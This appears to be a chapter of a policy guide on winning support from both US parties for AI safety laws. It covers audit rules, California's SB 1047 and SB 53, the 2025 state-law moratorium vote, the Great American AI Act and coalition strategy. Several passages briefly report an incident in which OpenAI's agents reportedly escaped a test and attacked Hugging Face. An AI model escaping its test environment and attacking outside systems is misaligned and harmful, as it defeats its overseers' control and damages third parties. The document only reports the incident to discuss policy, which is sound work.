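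Recommending a politician is much riskier. In a 2021 experiment, Zhang told about half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Learning this lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations. The flu-shot penalty works out at about 0.27 standard deviations, though that figure averages over people of all political views. The share of Trump supporters who asked to read a *Nature* article on vaccines also fell from 37% to 23%, and the endorsement changed hardly anyone's opinion of either candidate.

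Most people who write AI safety plans are advocates and might as well say so. Like an honest broker, they can still set out the alternatives fairly before explaining which one they prefer and why.

### Drafting the proposal

"Dangerous AI models need outside audits" combines a factual claim, a value judgement and a policy. The factual claim is that developers miss weaknesses that outsiders can find, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. The value judgement is that catching those weaknesses is worth some money and delay. The policy is a legal duty to hire an auditor. If a planner writes these separately, a reader can reject the audit requirement and still accept the evidence. This helps because people tend to doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy.

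*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four things that can make an AI bill partisan: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it falls into. The study draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and an analysis of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Sponsors could often avoid a party fight by moving a bill into a less partisan policy area, which the study calls "subsystem shopping". Research cited in the paper found support in both parties for using AI in disaster planning, but a partisan divide over consumer protection. A planner might therefore propose sending incident reports to an emergency-management office instead of a consumer agency.

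That advice has limits. Only about 2% of the legislators Jacobson and colleagues contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only bills that passed. They also found that legislators agreed less on stronger measures than on mild ones, and most safety plans need some of the stronger ones.

The next step is to offer more than one policy for the same aim, which here is to stop developers from releasing a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

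| Instrument | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety tests and the results | Nobody has to act on a bad result |
| Outside audit | An independent firm checks the tests and safeguards | The auditor may go easy on a paying client |
| Liability | Victims can sue a careless developer | Payment comes after the harm and may exceed the developer's assets |
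| Licensing | An agency must approve the model before release | Officials could use the power against companies they dislike |
| Procurement rules | The government buys only from developers that pass the tests | A developer can ignore the rules if it doesn't sell to the government |

A legislator who distrusts agencies may prefer liability, while one who thinks lawsuits come too late may prefer licensing. The alternatives offered can also change the preferences people express. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 57% would rather ban local data centres than allow them without AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety requirements and other safeguards, support for the same ban fell to 38%. Evidently, many people who chose the ban preferred it only to having no rules.

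But a list of options makes it easy for legislators to choose the weakest. The planner should say which options would fail on their own, as disclosure would here.

Duties also need measurable triggers. If a law covers "powerful" models, officials decide which companies it applies to, and they can be lenient with friends. A numerical threshold leaves less room for favouritism but goes out of date. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and each year engineers need two thirds less computing power to reach the same level of ability. After two years, that ability needs 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, calculations, which is far below the threshold. A second trigger based on what a model can do would cover such models, provided somebody tests them.

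Drafters should then imagine the new power in the hands of the party they like least. A Democrat who wants an agency to block models that harm "the public interest" can picture an official from the Trump administration using that phrase against a chatbot he considers too left-wing. A Republican who wants the armed forces to vet models in secret can picture a Democratic president giving the orders. If this alarms them, the power is probably too broad. The drafter can list the permitted grounds for a decision, require written reasons or allow a quick appeal to a court. Each of these makes abuse harder, but also makes it harder to deal with a danger that nobody thought to list.

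Finally, the planner should find a sponsor from each party before publishing. Once a bill appears under one party's name, legislators from the other can only join or oppose it. If they see the draft early, they can change it and have a reason to defend it. This takes time, though, and they may ask for something in return.

### Rewriting an audit rule

Here is an audit duty as an angry Democratic aide might write it:

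> Big Tech has put profit ahead of safety, fairness and democracy. A new AI Accountability Commission shall audit every powerful AI model before release for catastrophic risk, bias, misinformation and harm to workers. No developer may release a model that the Commission finds contrary to the public interest.

Most Republicans would vote against this, partly for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The opening sentence is the easiest part to fix, and changing it would not reduce safety. "Outside reviewers have found weaknesses that developers missed" is a stronger argument for an audit and contains no accusation.

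The next change is to remove bias, misinformation and harm to workers from the audit. Opponents could fairly describe a misinformation audit as government supervision of speech. Removing these subjects gives up some protection for people whom a biased model treats unfairly, although existing discrimination laws still apply. The bill may also lose the support of some Democrats who cared mainly about those subjects.

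The commission fails the test of the least-liked party because whichever president appoints its members could use it to punish companies. Private auditors could do the work instead, with a federal standards body checking their competence. A lottery would assign each developer an auditor and the law would fix the fee, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. But few private firms have the necessary skills, and private firms usually can't see classified information about weapons. Government specialists could run the few tests that need that information.

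The rule defines a "powerful" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company could still build a dangerous model, so the rule also covers any model that reaches a set score on a published test of biological or cyber abilities. Even so, it could miss some dangerous models, because a small company might never run the test.

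The hardest change limits the power to block a release. In the first draft, the commission can stop any model for as long as it likes. In the revised version, the developer must wait 45 days if the auditor finds that the model's safeguards fail against a listed danger, and the attorney general can ask a court to extend the wait. This is the largest loss of safety in the rewrite, because the developer can still release the model if the danger isn't on the list or the judge isn't convinced in time.

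Having the auditor also check whether a foreign government could steal the model improves safety. It also gives legislators who care mostly about China a reason to support the bill. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for developers. However, the public would see less of the report, because publishing security weaknesses would help thieves.

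The result reads as follows:

> Outside reviewers have found weaknesses that developers missed. Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall obtain an audit from an accredited firm assigned by lottery. The auditor shall check the safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, loss of human control, and theft of the model. If a safeguard fails, the developer shall wait 45 days before release, and the attorney general may ask a court to extend the delay.

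If the bill also protected developers who pass the audit from lawsuits, it would favour Republicans instead. The protection would please the industry and some Republicans, but it would weaken liability and lose the support of many Democrats.

Some Republicans would still oppose the revised rule, however neutral its wording, because they don't want any new federal duty on business. The near-unanimous vote for audits in Illinois is only modestly encouraging, because an Illinois auditor can't delay a release.

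### From SB 1047 to SB 53

A similar rewrite happened in California with real bills. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
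| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Final vote in the state Assembly | 48 to 16 | 59 to 7 |

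A developer that spent $100 million on computing to train a model could have faced a $10 million fine for a first violation under SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. In the summer of 2025, Wiener's SB 53 still required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September.

The fight over these bills was not mainly between the parties. Democrats held 62 of the Assembly's 80 seats in 2024, so at least 14 of them did not vote for SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, opposed it, while Elon Musk, by then a Trump supporter, backed it. In 2025, at most seven of the Assembly's 20 Republicans voted against SB 53, and the rest voted for it or didn't vote.

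Wiener needed Newsom's signature in both years, but he didn't need Republican votes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report emphasised transparency. SB 53 followed much of that advice, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. So the concessions did more to win the governor's signature and some industry support than to win over Republicans.

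Whether the trade was worth it depends on what other states and Congress do next. California gave up its audits and its rule against releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, but it got a law that companies have to obey. Less than a year later, Illinois adopted a law with audits, which suggests that a weak first law needn't prevent a stronger one. But if Congress overrides state laws before more states follow, California will have lost more by dropping audits.

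### How wording and messengers change support

Voters' opinions on AI rules don't yet divide neatly into left and right. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies. They varied three features of the policies to estimate how much each one mattered. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to companies as regulators, by a much smaller margin. People on the left and right did not clearly differ in these preferences.

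Party differences can still appear when the wording changes. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release. Support for federal testing for national security was lower, at 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. A planner who adds "national security" to win Republicans might lose supporters in both parties. The two questions described somewhat different policies, though, so the phrase may not explain the whole drop.

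The same survey asked two questions about a formal review before release. One asked about the review by itself, and 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. The other compared a review like the one for new drugs with a lighter approach, and 68% of respondents favoured the review. The Star-Telegram reported the same overall support for a formal review, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans in favour. If its figures come from the second question, mentioning drug regulation or offering a lighter alternative raised support among Democrats but not Republicans.

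Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, and the highest figure came from a question that favoured oversight. Respondents chose between safeguards against biological weapons and uncontrollable AI, and a policy that made users responsible for any illegal activity and put no duties on developers. People campaigning against the bill would describe the choice differently.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to longer arguments. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and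 attacked Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophic risk much more believable.

Conservatives were more open to specific measures, such as a shutdown switch or mandatory incident reports, than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that regulators would do the job properly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. People in the July groups supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a planner may not need to convince people to worry about it to get a bill passed.

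These are useful clues, but Engagious gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. They also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not explain all of the improvement.

Other research has also found that people respond better to present and concrete dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. But advocates who campaign about children may get rules on chatbots for teenagers and no rules on training dangerous models. A message about jobs or children is honest if the proposal would protect them, but the audit rule above would do little for either.

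Messages can also lower support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, an American experiment with 2,142 people, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that good news about AI's effects on the environment made people less favourable to regulating AI. Companies have plenty of money to spread such news.

Legislators may be easier to interest than voters. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, emailed state legislators about AI policy and counted how many clicked on links or signed up for a webinar, which measures interest but not willingness to vote for a bill. Compared with a control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. An ethical message worked as well as an economic one, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as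 important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party.

There is less evidence on messengers. Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum (2023), in *Public perception of scientists*, found that a scientist's party affects whether Americans want them to advise their local government, so the choice of spokesperson probably matters for AI as well. The best test would show Democrats and Republicans the same proposed AI rule, with the messenger assigned at random. A planner who can afford a survey of a few thousand people could run this test before choosing who testifies.

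### When tailoring looks like opportunism

Results like these tempt advocates to write one message for each party. Anton Leicht warned against this in May 2025, when many AI policy groups that had tailored their work to the Biden administration were hurriedly rewriting it for Trump's. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argued that officials can see why a group that has spent years calling for regulation suddenly talks about "American supremacy", and that the group loses its reputation as a neutral expert without becoming an ally. Leicht also mocked groups that called a project "America First" merely because it was in America.

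Opportunism also damages relations with the other party. An alliance with Republicans is believable only if advocates give something up for it, usually the trust of Democrats. He thought advocates would most likely fail to change Republican policy but sound right-wing enough for Democrats to reject them as well. He also thought Republicans might well lose the 2026 midterms, after which groups that had courted them would have to win back Democrats.

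A group that judges every idea by what the current Congress might accept will throw away ideas that the next one could pass. Officials can also use its slogans to defend policies it opposes. Leicht's example is the Trump administration, which defended scrapping Biden's limits on chip exports by saying that America had to win the AI race, a phrase AI policy groups had been repeating for months.

He offers no measurements to support this, and lobbyists for other causes adjust their language all the time without obvious harm. He partly accepts that point, and thinks a group should emphasise its policies that really do suit an administration, such as those on competition with China or protecting American workers. But he warns groups against pretending to fit when their main aims are treaties with China or extensive oversight of developers.

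In the Engagious results, the August script worked with both conservatives and liberals, so advocates can probably often use one message for both. The script began with current worries, such as jobs and privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face attack, future dangers and finally specific rules. An advocate can still emphasise theft of models to a defence committee and whistleblowers to a labour committee, as long as the bill deals with both. It helps to imagine each committee reading the notes prepared for the other. A difference in emphasis would probably bother nobody, but the press would soon report contradictory promises.

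### Should safety groups stay silent on other causes?

A politically neutral bill may not help much if its promoters regularly argue online about immigration. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares them to an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth and then posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people start to wonder how serious the threat is.

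The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as limits on computing power and treaties, from "hobby politics", which covers everything else. It says safety organisations should take no official positions on unrelated subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety. People in more public roles should keep their other causes more private. This is a real sacrifice for staff who care about those causes, and some good people may refuse to work under this rule.

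A commenter on the essay pointed out that many people in AI safety see these causes as related. They think AI risk, like many other problems, arises because people, companies and countries fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit. If that is right, someone who works on electoral reform or stronger international institutions is also working on AI safety.

The diagnosis may well be correct, but electoral reform could take decades, and many people in AI safety expect to have only a few years. Tying audits to electoral reform also gives everyone who opposes the reform a new reason to oppose audits. Someone who accepts the diagnosis can support a separate organisation that works on electoral reform.

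In borderline cases, a planner can ask which step in the plan would fail if the organisation said nothing about an issue. An organisation that wants limits on chip exports has to talk about China. If its plan needs more AI experts in government, it may have to take a position on visas for skilled workers, but not on immigration generally. Neither goal gives it a reason to comment on housing or the Middle East.

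Another commenter offered Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as a counterexample, because he posts about dozens of subjects and still seems sincere about climate change. The essay's author replied that every extra cause drives away people who disagree with it and does nothing for the main cause. Neither had evidence about how many people extra causes drive away.

Zhang's experiment suggests that an organisation with a reputation for neutrality stands to lose more trust by taking sides than one that everybody already considers partisan. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden damaged trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought the journal would never endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had. Endorsing a presidential candidate is a much bigger step than posting about zoning, so a stray opinion probably does less damage.

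## Building support in more than one party

An organisation that keeps quiet about unrelated causes still needs allies, and those allies will have causes of their own. In 2025, AI safety groups joined a very mixed coalition to stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. A year later, much of that coalition, including the safety groups, opposed a bill that contained many of the safety rules they had asked for.

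### How the Senate voted 99 to 1

The proposed moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Its supporters put it in President Trump's main budget bill, which opponents could not filibuster. Everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made complying with the moratorium a condition for states to share $500 million in broadband money.

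Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how opposition grew after the House passed the bill. (MAGA, or "Make America Great Again", is Trump's political movement.) Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, realised that the moratorium would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children, and that legislators could do nothing about it for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other governors. They said they supported American dominance in AI, but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens.

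Republicans held 53 Senate seats. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans had to join them, and three had already broken with their party: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Both sides therefore wanted the vote of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cruz offered her a five-year moratorium with some exemptions. Steve Bannon and others protested to her office, and the deal collapsed. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium.

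Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that at about one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". After that, supporters of the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who didn't. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many senators want to regulate AI. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans, and it might have been different if Blackburn had kept to her deal.

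The opponents had quite different reasons.

| Part of the coalition | Examples | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Republican state politicians | Paxton, Sanders | To keep the states' power to protect residents, especially children |
| Populists on the right | Bannon, Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene | To stop technology companies escaping regulation, and to defend states' rights |
| Religious conservatives | Evangelical ministers and writers | To protect children and humanity's special place in creation |
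| The left | Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders | To protect workers and consumers from powerful companies |
| AI safety groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI | To keep state safety laws possible while Congress did nothing |

Some of these people don't believe in the danger that worries the safety groups most. Roger McNamee, an investor and a critic of the industry, told Woolf that companies began talking about "p-doom" (the probability that AI causes a catastrophe) to make their product look revolutionary. He thinks a statistical process applied to stored data can't threaten humanity's existence. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind, and an audit wouldn't obviously resolve that objection.

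None of this mattered in July 2025, because people can vote down a bill without agreeing on what it should contain, which they would have to do to pass one.

### The price of a broad coalition

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), two more members of each party joined them. Obernolte and Trahan argued that a policy for such a powerful technology would last only if it was "written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking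 the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sets out what each side would get. The largest developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, undergo outside audits and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. They would also have to hire federally licensed private firms to judge whether those plans reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That goes further than the Illinois law, under which auditors check a company against its own standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license these firms, could receive $100 million a year instead of $15 million. State attorneys general would share the power to enforce the rules, so states could still enforce them if a president who disliked them did not.

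In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models. California would lose its law requiring developers to summarise their training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. Federal versions would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on civil rights, employment, child sexual abuse material and privacy would remain in force.

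Safety groups rejected the offer. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed any preemption of state rules on developing or using AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI appreciated the attempt but thought the states should continue to lead, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

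Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said in the same article that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". This seems inconsistent with the audits and the list of state laws that would survive, but the list doesn't determine how courts will interpret it. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging suicide, for example, the state would call this a rule about use, but a developer could argue that it is a rule about development because the only way to comply is to train the model differently. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. That seems to be the best argument against the draft,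 though better wording might have addressed much of it.

In *The Flood*, Leicht liked the draft and thought the safety groups had misjudged it. He argued that it offered real gains in safety, but that Americans for Responsible Innovation ignored them in advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He attributed this partly to a belief that a better deal would come later, and partly to the groups' 2025 alliance with unions, child-safety groups and populists, who would never give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk alone. A safety group that wanted to accept such a trade would have had to break with these allies.

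Leicht conceded that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He was more worried about the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the coalition about copyright, privacy or jobs. That politician may see what happened to Trahan and decide that proposing anything new brings a scolding and an advertising campaign. Leicht gave no example of a politician who was scared off, though such people are hard to identify because they stay quiet.

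### What became of the two bills

The sponsors divided the draft because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act, which the same six members introduced on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his pessimism about controlling AI, called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

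The new bill would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which should reassure companies that fear arbitrary orders from the White House.

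In other ways the bill was less strict. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed firm to judge their safeguards. The bill also defined acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a company expected a model to bring $500 billion in benefits, with a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 billion. The model could therefore pass, although few people would call a 10% chance of disaster acceptable.

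The preemption clause also became narrower and explicitly protected laws on minors. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan switched to floor preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She also wanted new audit and disclosure duties for companies that use AI to build better AI.

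At the start of December the House had passed neither the package nor the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the FRONTIER Act, will then have a Democratic majority. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to lead the committee.

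The groups that rejected the June draft were offered better terms within six months. Their opposition probably helped bring this about, though the Hugging Face attack and the Democratic victory may have mattered more. But the new terms may drive away the bill's main Republican supporter, and no federal safety law exists yet. If Trahan's new version passes the House on Democratic votes and then fails in the Senate, Leicht's criticism will look stronger.

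### Champions in both parties

Leicht proposes giving politicians of every kind somebody they can work with. A Republican who distrusts his party's line on technology might listen to a donor worried about AI, he writes, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes the industry won't want to be seen with the usual supporters of regulation, and a left-wing populist won't want to meet a group with ties to the developers. He therefore wants many separate organisations, some hawkish on national security and others calling for a pause, each able to explain to its own audience why a safety law is good. Without them, he doubts any bill will get 60 votes in the Senate.

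He accepts that these organisations would sometimes fight one another, and thinks competition would improve their ideas. But legislators might use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. Opponents would also look for common donors. If the same few AI employees funded the hawkish group and the pause group, a reporter could present both as front groups.

Planners who want Republican champions also have to decide which Republicans to work with. Before the midterms, Leicht urged safety advocates to make a deal with the "tech right", the investors and officials from the technology industry around Trump, such as David Sacks. Their influence came more from expertise and money than from votes, so he expected it to shrink as AI became a bigger issue. He thought they would be replaced by populists who would understand the technology less and regulate it worse. Hawley's tough bills didn't reassure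 him, because a senator risks little by proposing a bill that won't pass.

Yet pressure from the populists defeated the moratorium, while the tech right's friends in the US Senate were trying to save it. In February 2026 the White House opposed even a modest bill on safety plans and incident reports from Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent when the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate. A planner shouldn't assume that the tech right is ready to make a deal just because making one would be wise.

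In June, Fiefia ran against a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but a Republican can evidently defy the White House on AI and still win a primary.

A champion doesn't have to be a moderate. The Los Angeles Times reports that Obernolte has stayed close to Trump's supporters, voted against certifying the 2020 election result and won Trump's endorsement several times. Some Democrats will find that record hard to forgive, but it also makes him hard to dismiss as a Democrat in disguise. He also has a graduate degree in AI, which is rare among politicians in either party.

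By late 2026 Congress had several such partnerships. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, lead the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal House group. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus already has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. These partnerships are a good start, although it is slightly worrying that both involve the same Republican.

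A bill with sponsors from different parties can still be weak. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill came days after the Hugging Face attack but might not have covered it, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

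### An alliance with the left

Other advocates would concentrate on Democrats. Leicht summarises their case but disagrees with it. They argue that Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can win office or build a majority against the unions, the child-safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that a safety group should join that coalition and accept the coalition's terms. Much of the left already distrusts big technology companies, so it doesn't need to be persuaded that these companies need rules.

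The November elections strengthened this case. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, so their committee chairs will choose which bills get a hearing. They will also hold 30 governorships and fully control six more state governments than before. California's experience shows that a state with a large Democratic majority can pass a safety law without Republican votes.

The strategy is much weaker in Congress, where Democrats will still need four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Federal preemption could also override state laws passed on Democratic votes, and resisting it requires Republican support, as it did in 2025. Climate politics gives another reason for caution, since Republican voters grew more doubtful about climate change as they heard more Democrats talk about it.

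A safety group can form a looser alliance by working one bill at a time. It can help a Democratic chair write a good bill and testify for it alongside a union, then do the same with a Republican the next week. The alliance becomes partisan if the group's plan works only when Democrats keep winning. The AFL-CIO set a useful precedent in June when it opposed preemption even though three of the draft's six sponsors were Democrats. Republicans can more easily work with an ally that judges bills rather than parties, at least on a single vote.

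### People who work on present harms

Many of the left's natural experts on AI study the harm it already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They have often got on badly with people worried about catastrophe. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter dwelt on an imaginary future and ignored the exploitation of workers, taking of data and concentration of power already under way.

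People focused on AI's immediate harms feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from those AI was already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. So campaigners on the two issues probably aren't competing for the public's concern. They may still compete for a legislature's time, since the hours a committee uses for a hearing on bioweapons can't go to one on biased hiring software.

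Whether a joint platform widens support depends on which harms it covers. Child safety brought Republicans such as Paxton into the fight over the moratorium. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. His parents testified before the Senate in September 2025, and politicians of both parties took up the subject. People on both sides also worry about jobs. But rules against bias and misinformation tend to sound like Democratic projects, and since Trump attacked "engineered social agendas," an American safety group that put them in its platform would lose many Republicans.

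Fiefia's bill, introduced in one of the most Republican states, required both safety plans for catastrophic risks and child-protection plans for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use. Nobody on the House committee voted against it, but the White House objected. According to Keith, Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring the proposal back in the coming session.

Groups forming a joint platform can easily overlook that each partner will expect the others to hold out for its demands. This is how safety groups came to campaign against audits they wanted. A planner can avoid much of this trouble by cooperating on particular measures instead. Incident reports could cover both a chatbot that harms a child and a model that escapes a test. Whistleblower protection helps an employee who discovers bias as much as one who discovers a dangerous ability. The partners can support each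 other's bills where they agree, and tell each other early which compromises they would accept alone.

Gebru's side can fairly complain that this advice leaves bias and discrimination to others whenever those issues are politically inconvenient. A safety group that drops them from its platform should at least not trade away the laws that deal with them. The Trahan–Obernolte draft preserved general civil rights laws, which suggests that such a trade isn't always necessary.

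### A mass movement outside the parties

The remaining strategy is to organise the public directly. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, holds protests. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. People who favour this approach think polite conversations with officials have achieved all they can, and that politicians will act only when enough voters demand it.

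Shortly before the book came out, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would do more harm than good. His first reason was that useful policies keep changing with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement in 2023 around stopping at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10²⁵ calculations, their demand would already have been unworkable. Experts can revise a proposal in an afternoon, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed by the change, and the movement may split. His example was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but couldn't get them to support another.

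A movement also needs to know whether it is succeeding. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, and if seatbelt laws stop helping, they can turn to speed limits. Nobody can measure a reduction in extinction risk that way. A developer might keep its most advanced model for internal use, which would look like a victory for caution but would hide the model from the public.

Leicht expected simpler causes to fill the gap. Most people who dislike AI are angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or big companies, so a movement has to draw on that anger to grow. Once members with those concerns are the majority, they can set its direction. Politicians may then satisfy the movement with a popular AI rule that does nothing about catastrophic risk.

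His last argument was about credibility. He thought senators took the revolt against the moratorium seriously because they believed it was genuine. If reporters had found that safety donors had spent the previous year organising it, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the phone calls as astroturfing (a paid campaign made to look spontaneous). A politician who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about the millions who might agree with them, and a paid campaign is poor evidence of wider agreement. Expert groups would also suffer, because opponents would blame them for whatever the protesters did.

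Movement-builders have answers to most of this. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 that ordinary people don't need the technical details to see that a company shouldn't build something it can't control. A demand to stop is also less likely to go out of date than a numerical threshold. That answers Leicht's complaint about changing policies, but only for people who want a pause. It is hard to build a public campaign around a proposal such as an audit with a 45-day delay.

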